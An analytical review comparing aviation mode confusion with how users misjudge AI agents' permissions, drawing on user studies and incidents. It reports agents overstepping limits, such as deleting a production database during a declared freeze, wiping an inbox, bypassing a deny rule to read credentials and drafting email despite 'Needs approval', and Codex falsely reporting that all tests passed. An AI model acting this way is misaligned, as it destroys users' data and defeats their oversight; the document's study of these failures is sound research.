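They found three aims in the proposals. Twelve proposals tried to spare users the work of writing rules, eleven expressed the rules in a formal system, and twelve enforced them deterministically, meaning that compliance did not depend on a language model's judgement. No proposal fully achieved all three. This is understandable, because the easiest rule for a user to write is a sentence, which something then has to translate into a check. If a model does the translating, it may misinterpret the sentence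 before any deterministic enforcement begins.

Their count of deterministic systems includes three that ask the user for permission. This classification is reasonable because software enforces the answer, but it assumes the user's answer is good, and the people in Yan's study often approved actions they had not requested.

The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and a model that reviewed actions with little explanation. The clearest mismatch between a setting and what happened was in the Claude chatbot, where users can set a tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". The chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though that action was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log confirms this and shows that the request was recorded as needing no approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt, but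 this reply is weak evidence of the cause. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

These users would have found the setting, selected it and read it correctly, so they would not have confused an instruction with a setting. The only other options were to always allow the tool or to block it, so they had no way to get the behavior that "Needs approval" appeared to describe.

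Other mismatches involved how long a permission lasted or where it applied. A warning in Cowork suggested that starting a new task would end the permission to delete files, but the old session kept that permission and restored it if the user reopened the session. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval to access Gmail, but its agent mode accessed Gmail freely through a remote browser that had no permission settings. Codex disclosed its reviewer more clearly, with a visible switch that was off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

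Michael and Roesner could not see the internal workings of these products, which also change quickly, and only one of the five products, Codex, was a coding agent. Their walkthroughs therefore show that a permission label can misdescribe what a product does, but not how many products have this problem or how many users it misleads.

### Changing the mode or changing the label

Claude Code's plan mode could have a separate label for sessions where its blocks are off. That would help users who notice and understand it, but the pilots who looked at the wrong mode's name and did nothing show that seeing a label isn't always enough. It would be better to enforce the blocks whenever the plan mode label appears. Users then wouldn't need to know how the session had started, and the interface would have one fewer hidden condition to display.

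Mode labels also have to match the mode in force. Claude Code users can follow a session on their own computer from a phone or browser. In earlier versions, the remote display could show the wrong mode, although the permission prompts followed the real one. Anthropic has since fixed this for most modes, but the session still doesn't report bypass mode. If someone switches to bypass in the terminal, the remote display keeps the old label, and a user away from the computer would see a stricter mode than the real one.

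A better label or a stricter plan mode doesn't help someone who types "change nothing" and never looks for a mode. The product would have to connect that sentence to the setting, perhaps by recognising the request and offering to switch modes. Claude Code already does part of this, because typing `/plan` before a message selects plan mode, while typing "just plan" only instructs the model. But the two look almost the same in a message box, and Yue's "STOP OPENCLAW" may have failed for this reason. An offer that the user accepts with a click wouldn't depend on exact wording, though people might dismiss it if it appeared too often.

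Organisations can prevent some mode errors by limiting which modes users can select. In *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI describes its own configuration, which allows employees only the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, so nobody can select full access and forget that it is on. Employees can still mistake workspace-write for read-only, but a mistaken edit will stay within known folders unless a person, or the reviewer agent that OpenAI also uses, approves wider access.

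Codex users can also check the limits themselves. The `codex sandbox` command runs any command they choose under the sandbox, without involving the model. If they try to overwrite an unimportant file and fail, the sandbox has blocked the write. The test has to use the same settings as the real session, or it will check a different mode.

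## Studies of what users know about their agents' limits

People who are sure they know what an agent's sandbox blocks have little reason to test it. Studies of ordinary users give a better idea of how many people are wrong about their agents' limits than the well-known incidents do. Three preprints from 2026 come closest to measuring this, although users in those studies were not asked whether a rule they had typed was enforced.

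### The question researchers have not asked

Researchers could distinguish mode confusion from misplaced trust by asking users what would happen if the agent tried to break a rule they had typed. The same question could have distinguished the two in Lemkin's case. No published experiment appears to have asked users this, about either a typed message or a rules file, so there is only indirect evidence that people mistake written instructions for enforced limits.

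Some people who write about agents assume that users overestimate what written instructions can do. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, wrote that software teams rely on a rules file as if it were a control on the agent. But his experiment measured what four coding agents did with such a file, and he did not ask any teams what they believed.

The files people write are slightly more informative. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions for Claude Code. A language model picked out 870 security rules and compared each with the product's documented controls, and two security practitioners independently labelled a sample. About 4–16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, a developer can turn "Do not run rails credentials" into a deny rule because it names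 one command, but "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no equivalent because none of the built-in controls can search a commit for secrets. The developer gets no sign of which rule the software could enforce.

This doesn't show that the developers were mistaken. Some may have meant their rules as advice. Others may have set the same limit elsewhere, because Yan did not check which controls each project had switched on. The files also came from the top results of a GitHub search, and the extraction method caught only about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample that a person read in full. But even a developer who understood the difference could not have turned most of these rules into built-in settings.

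*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists users' bug reports, many of them about Claude Code. In one, the agent ignored a "never commit" rule in CLAUDE.md. In another, the agent kept editing infrastructure files despite more than 30 pages of rules and a skill (a file of instructions for a particular kind of task) that required permission first. In a third, an agent got around a deny rule and read a folder of credentials. Users reported the ignored instructions as product faults, just as they reported the failure of the deny rule, which is a setting. This suggests they expected the instructions to work, but people also file bug reports about features they know to be unreliable.

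People seem to treat writing a rule and enforcing it as different things when an interface separates the two. *ZORO* (2026) tested a tool with 12 participants, who chose which of their written rules to enforce and could see evidence that the agent had followed them. Each plan contained 10 to 15 rules, and participants enforced about nine per session. Those who trusted agents tended to enforce fewer. It is unknown what the same people would have assumed with only a text box.

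Users do have false beliefs about a related matter, how long a system remembers what they typed. Some chatbot users in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) thought memory never carries over from one conversation to the next. People who believe this may start a new chat to get rid of an instruction the chatbot keeps following. Yue apparently made the opposite mistake by expecting an instruction to last through one long conversation.

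### What practitioners say they understand

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents and then surveyed 115. Almost half the interviewees described their understanding of agent behaviour as partial or absent. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood it, 24.3% said they partly understood it, and one person said they did not understand it at all.

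The two samples may have differed, but much of the gap could also come from how the researchers asked. Interviewees had to explain what they understood, while survey respondents only had to tick a box. One interviewee understood "only observable things" and not how the agent worked internally. Someone like that could honestly tick "full understanding" if they were thinking of the agent's output. Salerno and colleagues warned against comparing the two groups directly and noted that people usually overrate their understanding. They did not test anyone's understanding, so their figures can't show whether practitioners are miscalibrated, as Sarter and Woods suspected pilots were.

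In the same survey, 62.6% said they doubted some of the actions that agents claimed to be taking. At least 41 of the 115 must therefore have both claimed full understanding and expressed doubt. Someone can know how a tool works and still distrust its reports, and Dhuri gives an example of why. In 11 of 36 steps with a rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had added itself did pass, but it failed more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. All 11 steps came from four small projects, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

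Doubt of this kind could keep a user from taking an agent's reply, "Understood, I'll only read", as proof of a read-only mode. But practitioners mostly resolve their doubts by looking at finished work. In the survey, 73.9% said they review the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they check its logs or stated reasoning. These checks can reveal a forbidden edit after it has happened, but they can't show whether anything would have blocked one.

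### Limits set in advance

The survey does not quite show whether people limit agents by instruction or by setting. After a screening question, 107 respondents answered questions about permissions, and 50.5% of them said they set guardrails in advance through configuration or skills. That answer combines the two methods, because configuration can include a deny rule that software enforces, while a skill is text for the model to read.

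The interviews are also ambiguous. One practitioner said of his team's agent that "there are directories you can't touch, or commands you can't play with". This sounds like a setting, but he could have been describing a line in CLAUDE.md. The researchers based the survey's answer options on the interviews, so the practitioners themselves may not have distinguished between settings and instructions.

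Two other interviewees described something closer to mode confusion. One was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working. "It ignored the instructions I'd given it," the interviewee said. Salerno and colleagues noted that the agent had not necessarily bypassed anything, because agents look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. If that is what happened, the interviewee had chosen a real mode but misunderstood what refusing a request did in it, blocking only individual actions when they meant to rule out an approach. The pilots whose aircraft stayed level in approach mode made a similar mistake.

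The other interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The interviewee expected the request to limit the agent to that project, but the agent changed others too.

Both are anecdotes recalled from memory. The sample may also overrepresent people with strong experiences of agent permissions, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and Reddit. But many participants wanted better information. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active, and 56.1% of respondents wanted finer control over what agents may do. Research prototypes don't fully meet this need either. Michael and Roesner found that few of the systems they reviewed let users edit or revoke permissions after granting them.

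### The email that went out without a preview

Practitioners have had time to learn what their agents do. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, instead studied 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech who had never used OpenClaw. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student used it for five tasks:

1. Find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents.
2. Draft and send an email to a professor.
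3. Compare three internship offers.
4. Plan a two-day schedule.
5. Pick the final version of an assignment and check that nothing was missing.

The documents were invented and the email came from a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent on five-point scales and wrote down what had seemed most confusing or risky.

Students' wish for the agent to ask before acting was strongest in the email task, averaging 4.65 compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. Although the task was to send an email, all 20 students objected that the agent had sent the message without checking with them, and 18 wanted a preview. One student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail" requiring a person to review the message first.

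"Should exist" may express only a wish. The student may have known all along that the agent would send the message at once, or assumed until then that it would pause. The researchers asked about expectations and concerns before the session, and 15 of the 20 students mentioned security and unintended actions. But they don't report asking what the agent would do when told to send an email, so the study shows what students wanted much more clearly than what they had believed.

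The schedule task produced a better example of a false expectation. The agent replied with a schedule and also saved it as a file, which the students hadn't asked for and the agent didn't mention. Eight of the 20 students were surprised by the file. It did no harm, and some might have been glad to have it.

Pochampally and colleagues found these reactions analogous to automation surprise in cockpits, because pilots have also been surprised by automation that acted correctly. But they argued that their students had experienced something separate, which they called delegation regret. In their view, a surprised pilot is confused about what the automation did or why. A student with delegation regret understands what the agent did and accepts that it did it well, but would not have authorised it. Confused users therefore need a better account of what the system has done, while users who feel regret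 need a chance to refuse before it acts.

Regret and surprise probably overlapped more than the researchers' categories suggest. A student who knew that the agent would send the email and later wished it had waited felt regret without surprise. But an automation surprise can be an action that the operator understands immediately afterwards, so the unexpected file could count as one, and so would the sent email for any student who expected the agent to pause first. Students' ratings of how well they knew beforehand what the agent would do were lowest for the email, at 3.20, though the differences between tasks were not statistically significant.

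All the students did the tasks in the same order, so the email was also the first time they saw the agent send anything to another person. The researchers acknowledged that part of the reaction was to a version of OpenClaw that sends messages without a preview, and may not apply to other agents. Thirteen of the 20 students asked for stronger confirmation prompts, but this doesn't show whether such prompts would protect them.

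### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning nobody had asked for them, and included buying travel insurance, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

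One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions a model passed to them. The third group first wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never", and the software applied it without further judgement by a model.

| Group | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person |
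|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People did all the blocking in the automated-review group as well, because the reviewing model could only allow an action or pass it to the user, and it passed on all seven overreach actions.

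The standing rules blocked few overreach actions because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions this group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants received prompts for the remaining 199 and approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

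People with standing rules also approved more of the overreach they were asked about, 66.8% compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. Selection could be one reason, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and no longer saw those prompts. But it doesn't explain everything. Across all three kinds of rule, 19 of the 35 people with standing rules let the assistant read private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test that explanation, and the numbers are small.

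This result limits what we can expect from replacing instructions with enforced rules. The rules worked as designed, but an enforced "ask" only makes the agent stop and wait, and the protection then depends on the user's answer. Yue's typed instruction did not stop her agent. An enforced rule probably would have halted it at the first deletion, but she would then have had to judge each request, or a batch of several hundred.

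"Never" rules came closer to the enforcement people usually hope for, since they blocked every overreach action they covered. They also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required, which helps explain why people avoided them. Even for private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was reasonable because they could not know what would come up that day. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related difficulty. When 205 people were given scenarios about sharing data with an assistant, they often granted too much access or too little.

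The experiment compared ways of dividing decisions between people, rules and a model. Software enforced the decisions in all three groups, and none relied on a typed instruction, so the results do not show that instructions are as good as enforced rules.

Not every approval of overreach is a mistake, either. All 31 rule writers who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and some people may have been happy to buy the insurance for $12. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions. They later approved 24 of the 56 prompts about actions they had said the assistant should never take, which is a better sign of a lapse than approval alone. They might have forgotten their earlier answer or changed their minds once they saw the details.

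No real money or private data was at stake, and the assignment to groups was not entirely random. Nineteen of the 35 people with standing rules joined in a later round of recruitment that put everyone in that group. Without those 19, the gap with the people who approved every action was 25.0 points, so the later recruits don't account for the result.

Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, with no reliable difference between groups, but those with standing rules let through the most overreach. Unlike the practitioners' survey, this study compares people's confidence with a measured outcome, although only at the group level. It is some of the best available evidence that a permission design can feel safer than it is.

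### Where the 93% approval rate comes from

Eighteen prompts are few compared with the number a user sees in a day of coding with an agent. Researchers worry that people who see hundreds will habituate, or stop paying attention to the prompts because they keep recurring. To support this concern, Salerno and colleagues cite the widely quoted figure that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code.

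The figure comes from one sentence in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no sample, period or method. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%, also without explaining how it was measured. It is unclear whether users became more permissive or Anthropic counted differently.

Neither rate shows that people have stopped reading. If 97 prompts in 100 are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. That comparison is limited, because someone may reject a good plan just to change a detail.

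The same article describes a more informative experiment, in which a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

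The decline is consistent with habituation, but it could have other causes. The article doesn't say whether the researchers chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. More importantly, more than 80% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the approvals. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened to a test machine. Anthropic also used these results to justify a change to its own product.

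Yan's participants did much better when they approved every action, blocking 59.6% of the overreach. Their prompts described each action in ordinary language, such as "Read your private messages", and seven of the 18 actions were unwanted. A coding agent's prompts often contain shell commands, and dangerous commands may be rare. If the wording accounts for much of the improvement, a confirmation prompt could protect people better by explaining an action's consequences than by showing the command.

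Practitioners describe themselves as more attentive than the testers proved to be. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 76.6% said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. These were different people working on their own projects, so they may really have been more attentive than the paid testers. But like the pilots surveyed about mode confusion, they couldn't report lapses they hadn't noticed.

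Automated review avoids fatigue, but it can still misinterpret what the user wanted. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user said as authorising it.

People who tire of prompts can also change their settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a program such as Python, which can run almost any other command, so a rule that appears to allow one program allows almost any command. Anthropic's figures don't show how many users realise this.

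Claude Code suspends these broad rules in auto mode and applies them in every other mode. A user who switches from auto to Manual to check each command may therefore see no prompt for commands that run through Python.

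## What the cases share and where aviation is a poor guide

A user who switches Claude Code to Manual and expects a prompt before every command can make the same mistake as the pilots whose aircraft stayed level in approach mode. The pilots had selected the mode they wanted but misjudged what it would do. Other operators made different kinds of mistakes, which the table compares.

| Case | What the operator did | Mode they believed in | Actual state | Available cue | How the error surfaced | Kind of false belief |
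|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737-300, omitted step | Entered a target but engaged no mode for it | Flying to the new target | Earlier mode still engaged | Mode display | Aircraft did not respond | Not engaged |
| 737-300, approach | Engaged approach mode without lowering the set altitude | Descending towards the runway | Approach mode, holding altitude | Altitude still set on the panel | Descent did not begin | Wrong about the mode's effect |
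| Flight 007 | Left the switch in heading, or turned it too late | Inertial navigation (inferred) | Heading mode | Missing light or "armed" light; distance from track | Crew apparently never discovered it | Not engaged |
| Royal Majesty | Set navigation mode and checked the position | Steering corrected by satellite | Dead reckoning | Small letters on the receiver | Ship ran aground | Lapsed |
| MD-88 | Armed a capture, then turned the vertical speed wheel | Climb that would level off | Climb without a limit | Blank where "ALT" had been | Aircraft passed 5,000 feet | Lapsed |
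| OpenClaw | Typed a rule to wait for approval | Suggest only | Able to delete throughout; rule probably lost | Compaction count, on request | Deletion commands in the chat | No lock to begin with; instruction probably lapsed |
| Replit | Declared a code freeze in the chat | Freeze, as a lock or as an order | Probably no freeze mode | No freeze setting to select | Database gone | Never existed, if he expected a lock |
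| PocketOS | Relied on written rules and stored a token | "Protected", perhaps confined to staging | Access to the whole account | Type of token | Database gone | Unclear |
| Cursor's Plan mode | Selected the mode | Read-only | Model could still edit | None reported | Unwanted edits | Wrong about the mode's effect |

The approach-mode pilots and the Cursor users meet the definition of mode confusion, but they had none of the three kinds of false belief described in the first section. Their mode existed, they had engaged it, and it had not lapsed. They needed a mode that did what its name suggested, or a display of what it was about to do. An indicator showing the mode's name would not have helped them.

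Everyone in the table who discovered the error did so from what the machine did or failed to do, not from a mode display. This is partly because a user who notices the wrong label and corrects it has no incident to report.

The column on beliefs is the least reliable. Investigators inferred what the crew of flight 007 believed from their relaxed conversation, and Lemkin and Crane had already lost a database when they described what they had expected. The 737-300 study is stronger on this point because the researchers could question the pilots during and after the flight.

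### Six predictions about agent users

The aviation research suggests six predictions. In the next table, "supported" means someone has measured the effect in people supervising agents, "anecdotal" means individual cases fit the prediction, and "untested" means there is no direct evidence either way.

| Prediction | Main aviation source | Verdict for agents |
|---|---|---|
| People omit the step that engages a mode when it is separate from stating the goal | Sarter and Woods's 737-300 study | Untested |
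| Routine success preserves a false belief | The 737-300 study; the Royal Majesty | Anecdotal |
| A missing cue goes unnoticed | The 737-300 study; flight 007 | Anecdotal |
| Expertise does not remove the error | The 737-300 study; the MD-88 | Anecdotal |
| Confidence exceeds knowledge | Debriefings in the 737-300 study | Supported, weakly |
| A mode display alone helps less than expected | The 747-400 eye-tracking study | Untested |

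The 737 pilots mostly omitted this step when the mode's button was away from the keyboard. Coding agents have a similar layout, with a message box where users can type "change nothing" and a separate control for the mode. Anthropic warns that asking Claude to change its mode doesn't work, which suggests that some people try it, but nobody seems to have counted them. Researchers could ask people to have an agent inspect a project without altering it, and record who selects plan mode and who only types the request. They would also need to find out who knew that plan mode existed, because people who didn't know about it could not have forgotten to select it.

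The best evidence that success preserves a false belief is Yue's account of becoming overconfident after weeks with a small inbox. In the *Concordat* experiment, the agent broke the confirmation rule only with difficult customers, which explains how this could happen to a careful person. But the experiment measured only how agents behaved, not what people concluded from watching them. An older case appears in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 695 reported failures of AI systems by how the interaction broke down. A Tesla driver had used the car's Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his fatal trip, the system was on for 37 minutes and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds, despite 13 warnings. The case shows that the pattern reaches ordinary users, but it may not hold for typed rules, because Autopilot is closer to an aircraft's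 automation than to a language model.

The missing-cue prediction fits Yue's case only loosely because her chat, unlike the 737 pilots' display, had no cue whose absence she could notice. If products start marking which rules the model can still read, researchers could test this prediction by removing a marker and timing how long users take to notice.

Experience helped pilots remember to engage modes, but Sarter and Woods saw major differences between experienced pilots and trainees on only three of the other simulator tasks. Yue worked in AI alignment and her agent still deleted her mail, so general expertise doesn't guarantee protection. Her case doesn't show how much practice with a particular agent would help. Someone whose agent has already lost a rule during compaction may well never rely on a chat message to set one again.

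The evidence on overconfidence is better for agents than for aviation, because Yan compared people's sense of control with what they let an assistant do. His three groups felt equally in control, but the group with standing rules let through the most overreach. This is still weak evidence of overconfidence, because the results are for groups rather than individuals, feeling in control is not the same as believing an agent is in a particular mode, and some participants may have been happy with what they approved.

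No study has tested whether a mode label on an agent changes what users do. The closest evidence concerns permission prompts. These are harder to overlook than a word in a status bar, yet most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command when prompted. A label could work better or worse than a prompt, because it is meant to remind users of a rule that applies to every command, whereas at a prompt they judge only one.

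### When compliance is a matter of degree

An autopilot is either in approach mode or not, and a pilot's belief about it is right or wrong. What the mode does is usually described in the manual, although Degani and Heymann found an important condition that was in no manual. A user's belief about a typed instruction is more like an estimate of how often the agent will comply. Someone who thinks an agent will break a rule once in 1,000 tasks when the true rate is once in 100 is wrong by a factor of ten, but it would be odd to call that mode confusion.

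The user also can't look up the true rate. It depends on the model, the task and everything else in the context window, and it can change when the company updates the model.

Relying on an instruction can also be sensible. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent breaks a typed rule in one task out of 100, and that setting up an enforced limit takes ten minutes for each task. If a breach takes an hour to repair, the limit saves an average of 0.6 minutes per task, so it isn't worth setting up. If a breach takes 40 hours to repair, the limit saves an average of 24 minutes per task and is well worth setting up. Two people with the same accurate belief about the agent could therefore both be right to make different choices.

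This only partly weakens the analogy with mode confusion, because users hold separate beliefs about how often an agent will comply and whether anything will stop it when it doesn't. The cockpit findings should apply best to the second belief, which concerns a question with a yes-or-no answer for any given action, as a question about an autopilot's mode does. But users get almost no evidence about that belief from an agent that nearly always complies.

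### Trained crews and everyone else

Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that earlier research on supervising automation dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions. Most people who use agents have had no training and delegate open-ended tasks in ordinary language.

Airlines also let pilots practise for failures. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM on what AI designers can learn from aviation, describes simulator training in which instructors routinely introduce faults so that pilots learn to diagnose them. Users of AI agents normally don't get this practice, so they first see an agent break a rule during real work.

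A crew also has backups. After the wet wipe turned off the DC-9's altitude hold, an alert sounded once the aircraft was 250 feet too high, according to the captain's report in AeroSafety World. Yue's agent would have needed something comparable in the mail service, such as a pause after the first 20 deletions.

These differences suggest that agent users will have larger gaps in their knowledge than pilots and will catch fewer of their errors. The size of the difference is unknown, because the simulator studies used situations chosen to cause trouble, and ordinary users may spend most of their time on tasks where a broken rule does little harm.

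Agent users can usually stop the agent and restore yesterday's files, whereas pilots have to keep the aircraft flying while they work out what has happened. But users need to have a backup and to notice the problem in time, and the request that deleted PocketOS's database took only nine seconds.

### Setting a machine or telling a person

The term "mode confusion" fits users who think of the agent as a machine and believe they have set its mode. Some users may think instead that they have told someone a rule. Sarter and Woods suspected that even some pilots thought this way, although autopilots, unlike agents, never replied "Understood".

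The two views lead to different errors. A user who believes they have set a machine may forget to operate the control, or assume that a setting applies until somebody changes it. If the agent misbehaves, they will look for a switch. A user who believes they have told a person may treat an acknowledgement as a commitment and expect the agent to pass the rule on to any subagents it launches. They will also expect it to apply the rule to cases the wording doesn't mention. If the agent misbehaves, they will probably repeat the rule more forcefully, as Yue did with "STOP OPENCLAW", and they may trust the agent more after it apologises.

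Crane's complaint makes more sense on the second view. A human colleague who had read the rule would have no excuse for deleting the volume, but nobody would blame a software filter for Git commands for failing to block the deletion. Lemkin's complaint about ignored orders also fits this view.

Product names encourage this way of thinking. Communications of the ACM observes that "co-pilot" implies a partner who converses fluently, works towards shared goals and accepts the pilot's direction. The metaphor is useful, according to the article, because it keeps the human in charge. But people may also infer from it that the agent wouldn't do something contrary to their goals, such as wiping their inbox.

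Pochampally and colleagues mention a well-known model that divides trust in someone into beliefs about their ability, goodwill and integrity. Users who think of an agent as a colleague may infer integrity from ability, and so expect an agent that writes excellent code to respect a freeze. The 20 students in their study did not draw this conclusion after seeing OpenClaw send an email without asking. They trusted it least on that task, at 3.10 out of 5, and objected even when they rated the result a success.

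People can often predict an agent's behavior well by thinking of it as a person. Developers train models to follow instructions and take their purpose into account, so someone who expected an agent to apply every rule literally would often be surprised. Compaction is an exception, because its effects are not what people would expect from either a machine or a person. A machine keeps a setting, and a person who forgets the exact wording of a rule usually remembers that there was one. After compaction, an agent can lose the rule completely but keep an exact record of which emails it has sorted.

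Researchers could find out which view people hold by showing them an agent that has acknowledged a rule and asking what will happen when a similar action comes up that the rule doesn't name, when the agent starts a subagent, and when the user opens a new session. The answers would also indicate what kind of warning might help. "This message does not change the agent's permissions" would correct users who believe they have changed a machine's settings. Users who think of the rule as something they told a colleague already know that, and need to be told how often the agent forgets such rules.

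### Explaining an error or renaming it

Human-factors researchers disagree about whether concepts of this kind explain anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticized such concepts as "folk models". Their main example was complacency, the idea that operators of reliable automation stop paying proper attention. They argued that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into specific things researchers can measure, that no observation could prove it false, and that people readily apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

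Mode awareness is open to the same objection. Suppose an investigator says a crew missed a mode change because they had lost mode awareness. If the only evidence for the loss is that they missed the change, the explanation is circular. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers put less weight on uncertain inferences about states of mind and instead study how people perform.

In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three concepts: situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own reports, and that many experiments had done so. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence could disprove claims about them. The distinction from performance matters for mode confusion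 because a researcher who recorded only performance would miss a pilot's false belief about the autothrottle until it affected how the pilot flew.

The dispute continues. De Winter and Eisma (2024) published a critique titled *Ergonomics & Human factors: fade of a discipline*. A reply, *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), objected that they had cited claims of a poor correlation between situation awareness and performance while ignoring a review of 243 studies. In that review, 89% of the studies with objective measures found that awareness predicted performance, and the average correlation was 0.46. A correlation of that size accounts for about a fifth of the variation in performance, which is respectable for a psychological measure but far too little to explain an individual accident.

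Dekker and Hollnagel's charge is largely fair when applied to the agent incidents. Saying "Lemkin lost his database because of mode confusion" adds nothing to the facts that he announced a freeze, that the agent could still delete the database, and that it did. An investigator could recommend an enforced freeze and independent backups without knowing what Lemkin believed. The label can also do harm by placing the fault in the user's thinking. An article in Communications of the ACM raises the same concern about automated systems in general, that people bear the brunt of the blame despite poor design.

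The charge of overgeneralisation also has some force, since "mode confusion" is useful only if it excludes cases like Crane's mistake about his token.

But we can't tell from performance alone which remedy would have worked. A clear notice that nothing enforced the freeze might have led Lemkin to protect the database some other way if he was confused about the mode, though he would have learned nothing from it if he had simply trusted the agent to obey.

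Mode confusion can also meet the standard that Parasuraman and his co-authors set if researchers measure the belief before the error. They could ask users what they expect a typed rule to do, then observe whether those users restrict the agent's access or check its work. If users who answer "the software would block it" take as many precautions as everyone else, mode confusion does not help explain these losses. Rushby's method meets a similar standard because it specifies a pilot's beliefs precisely enough for evidence to contradict them.

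In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) later objected more broadly to the widespread view of humans as components of a work system. Rushby's method is an extreme instance of this view because it represents the pilot as a second machine. That simplification is reasonable for finding flaws in an autopilot, but it leaves out why a person might knowingly rely on a typed rule, for example because a deadline is close and the product offers nothing better.

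### Twelve kinds of agent failure

The taxonomy by Wang, Zhu and colleagues comes close to what Dekker and Hollnagel recommended, because it classifies agent incidents with almost no reference to users' states of mind. The researchers took 695 incidents from two public repositories of AI failures, as of 17 June 2026, and sorted them into 12 kinds using observable evidence in the source reports. An incident could belong to several kinds. Two of the researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well (a kappa of 0.74 to 0.93, depending on the kind, where 1 is perfect agreement). They would probably have agreed less on a category for false beliefs about modes, because news reports seldom establish what a user believed.

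The taxonomy uses the three best-known incidents as examples of different kinds of failure:

- *Insufficient control* (81 incidents) means that users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent. The example is Replit's agent, which deleted the database during a freeze.
- *No timely intervention* (60 incidents) means that people can see a failure but have no real chance to stop it. The example is the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.
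- *Intervention or handoff failure* (42 incidents) means that an attempt to stop the agent does not restore human control. The example is Yue's unsuccessful stop commands.

This classification is a useful corrective to grouping all three cases as mode confusion, because it separates them by what each person could have done. Lemkin needed a limit that held, Yue needed a stop command that worked, and Crane needed a delay before the deletion took effect. Crane would have needed that delay whatever he believed about the written rules.

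The researchers' view of typed rules is much the same as the one the cockpit comparison supports. They describe a prohibition in a prompt as "a request the agent weighs against others", because it arrives through the same channel as every other instruction. Their definition of insufficient control includes users who lack assurance that a constraint they set will hold, but has no separate category for users who are wrongly sure that it will. The 81 incidents also include a smart speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. until police unplugged it, so the figure isn't a count of broken instructions, let alone of mistaken beliefs about them.

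The researchers warn that their counts cover publicly reported failures and don't measure how often each kind happens. The details also depend on the accuracy of the reports. The taxonomy states that Yue's emails were permanently lost, which the press coverage doesn't establish. It also describes PocketOS's backups as deleted, although Railway later restored the data.

All 12 kinds of failure occurred both when users took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone. More autonomy mostly changed the form a failure took. The clearest difference was in whether users had a chance to intervene in time. Of the 60 cases where they did not, 54 involved highly autonomous agents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that much depends on how someone has configured an agent, including how much it does between points of human involvement. The same model on the same task can fail differently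 under another configuration. Aviation research has concentrated instead on whether operators know which configuration the system is in.

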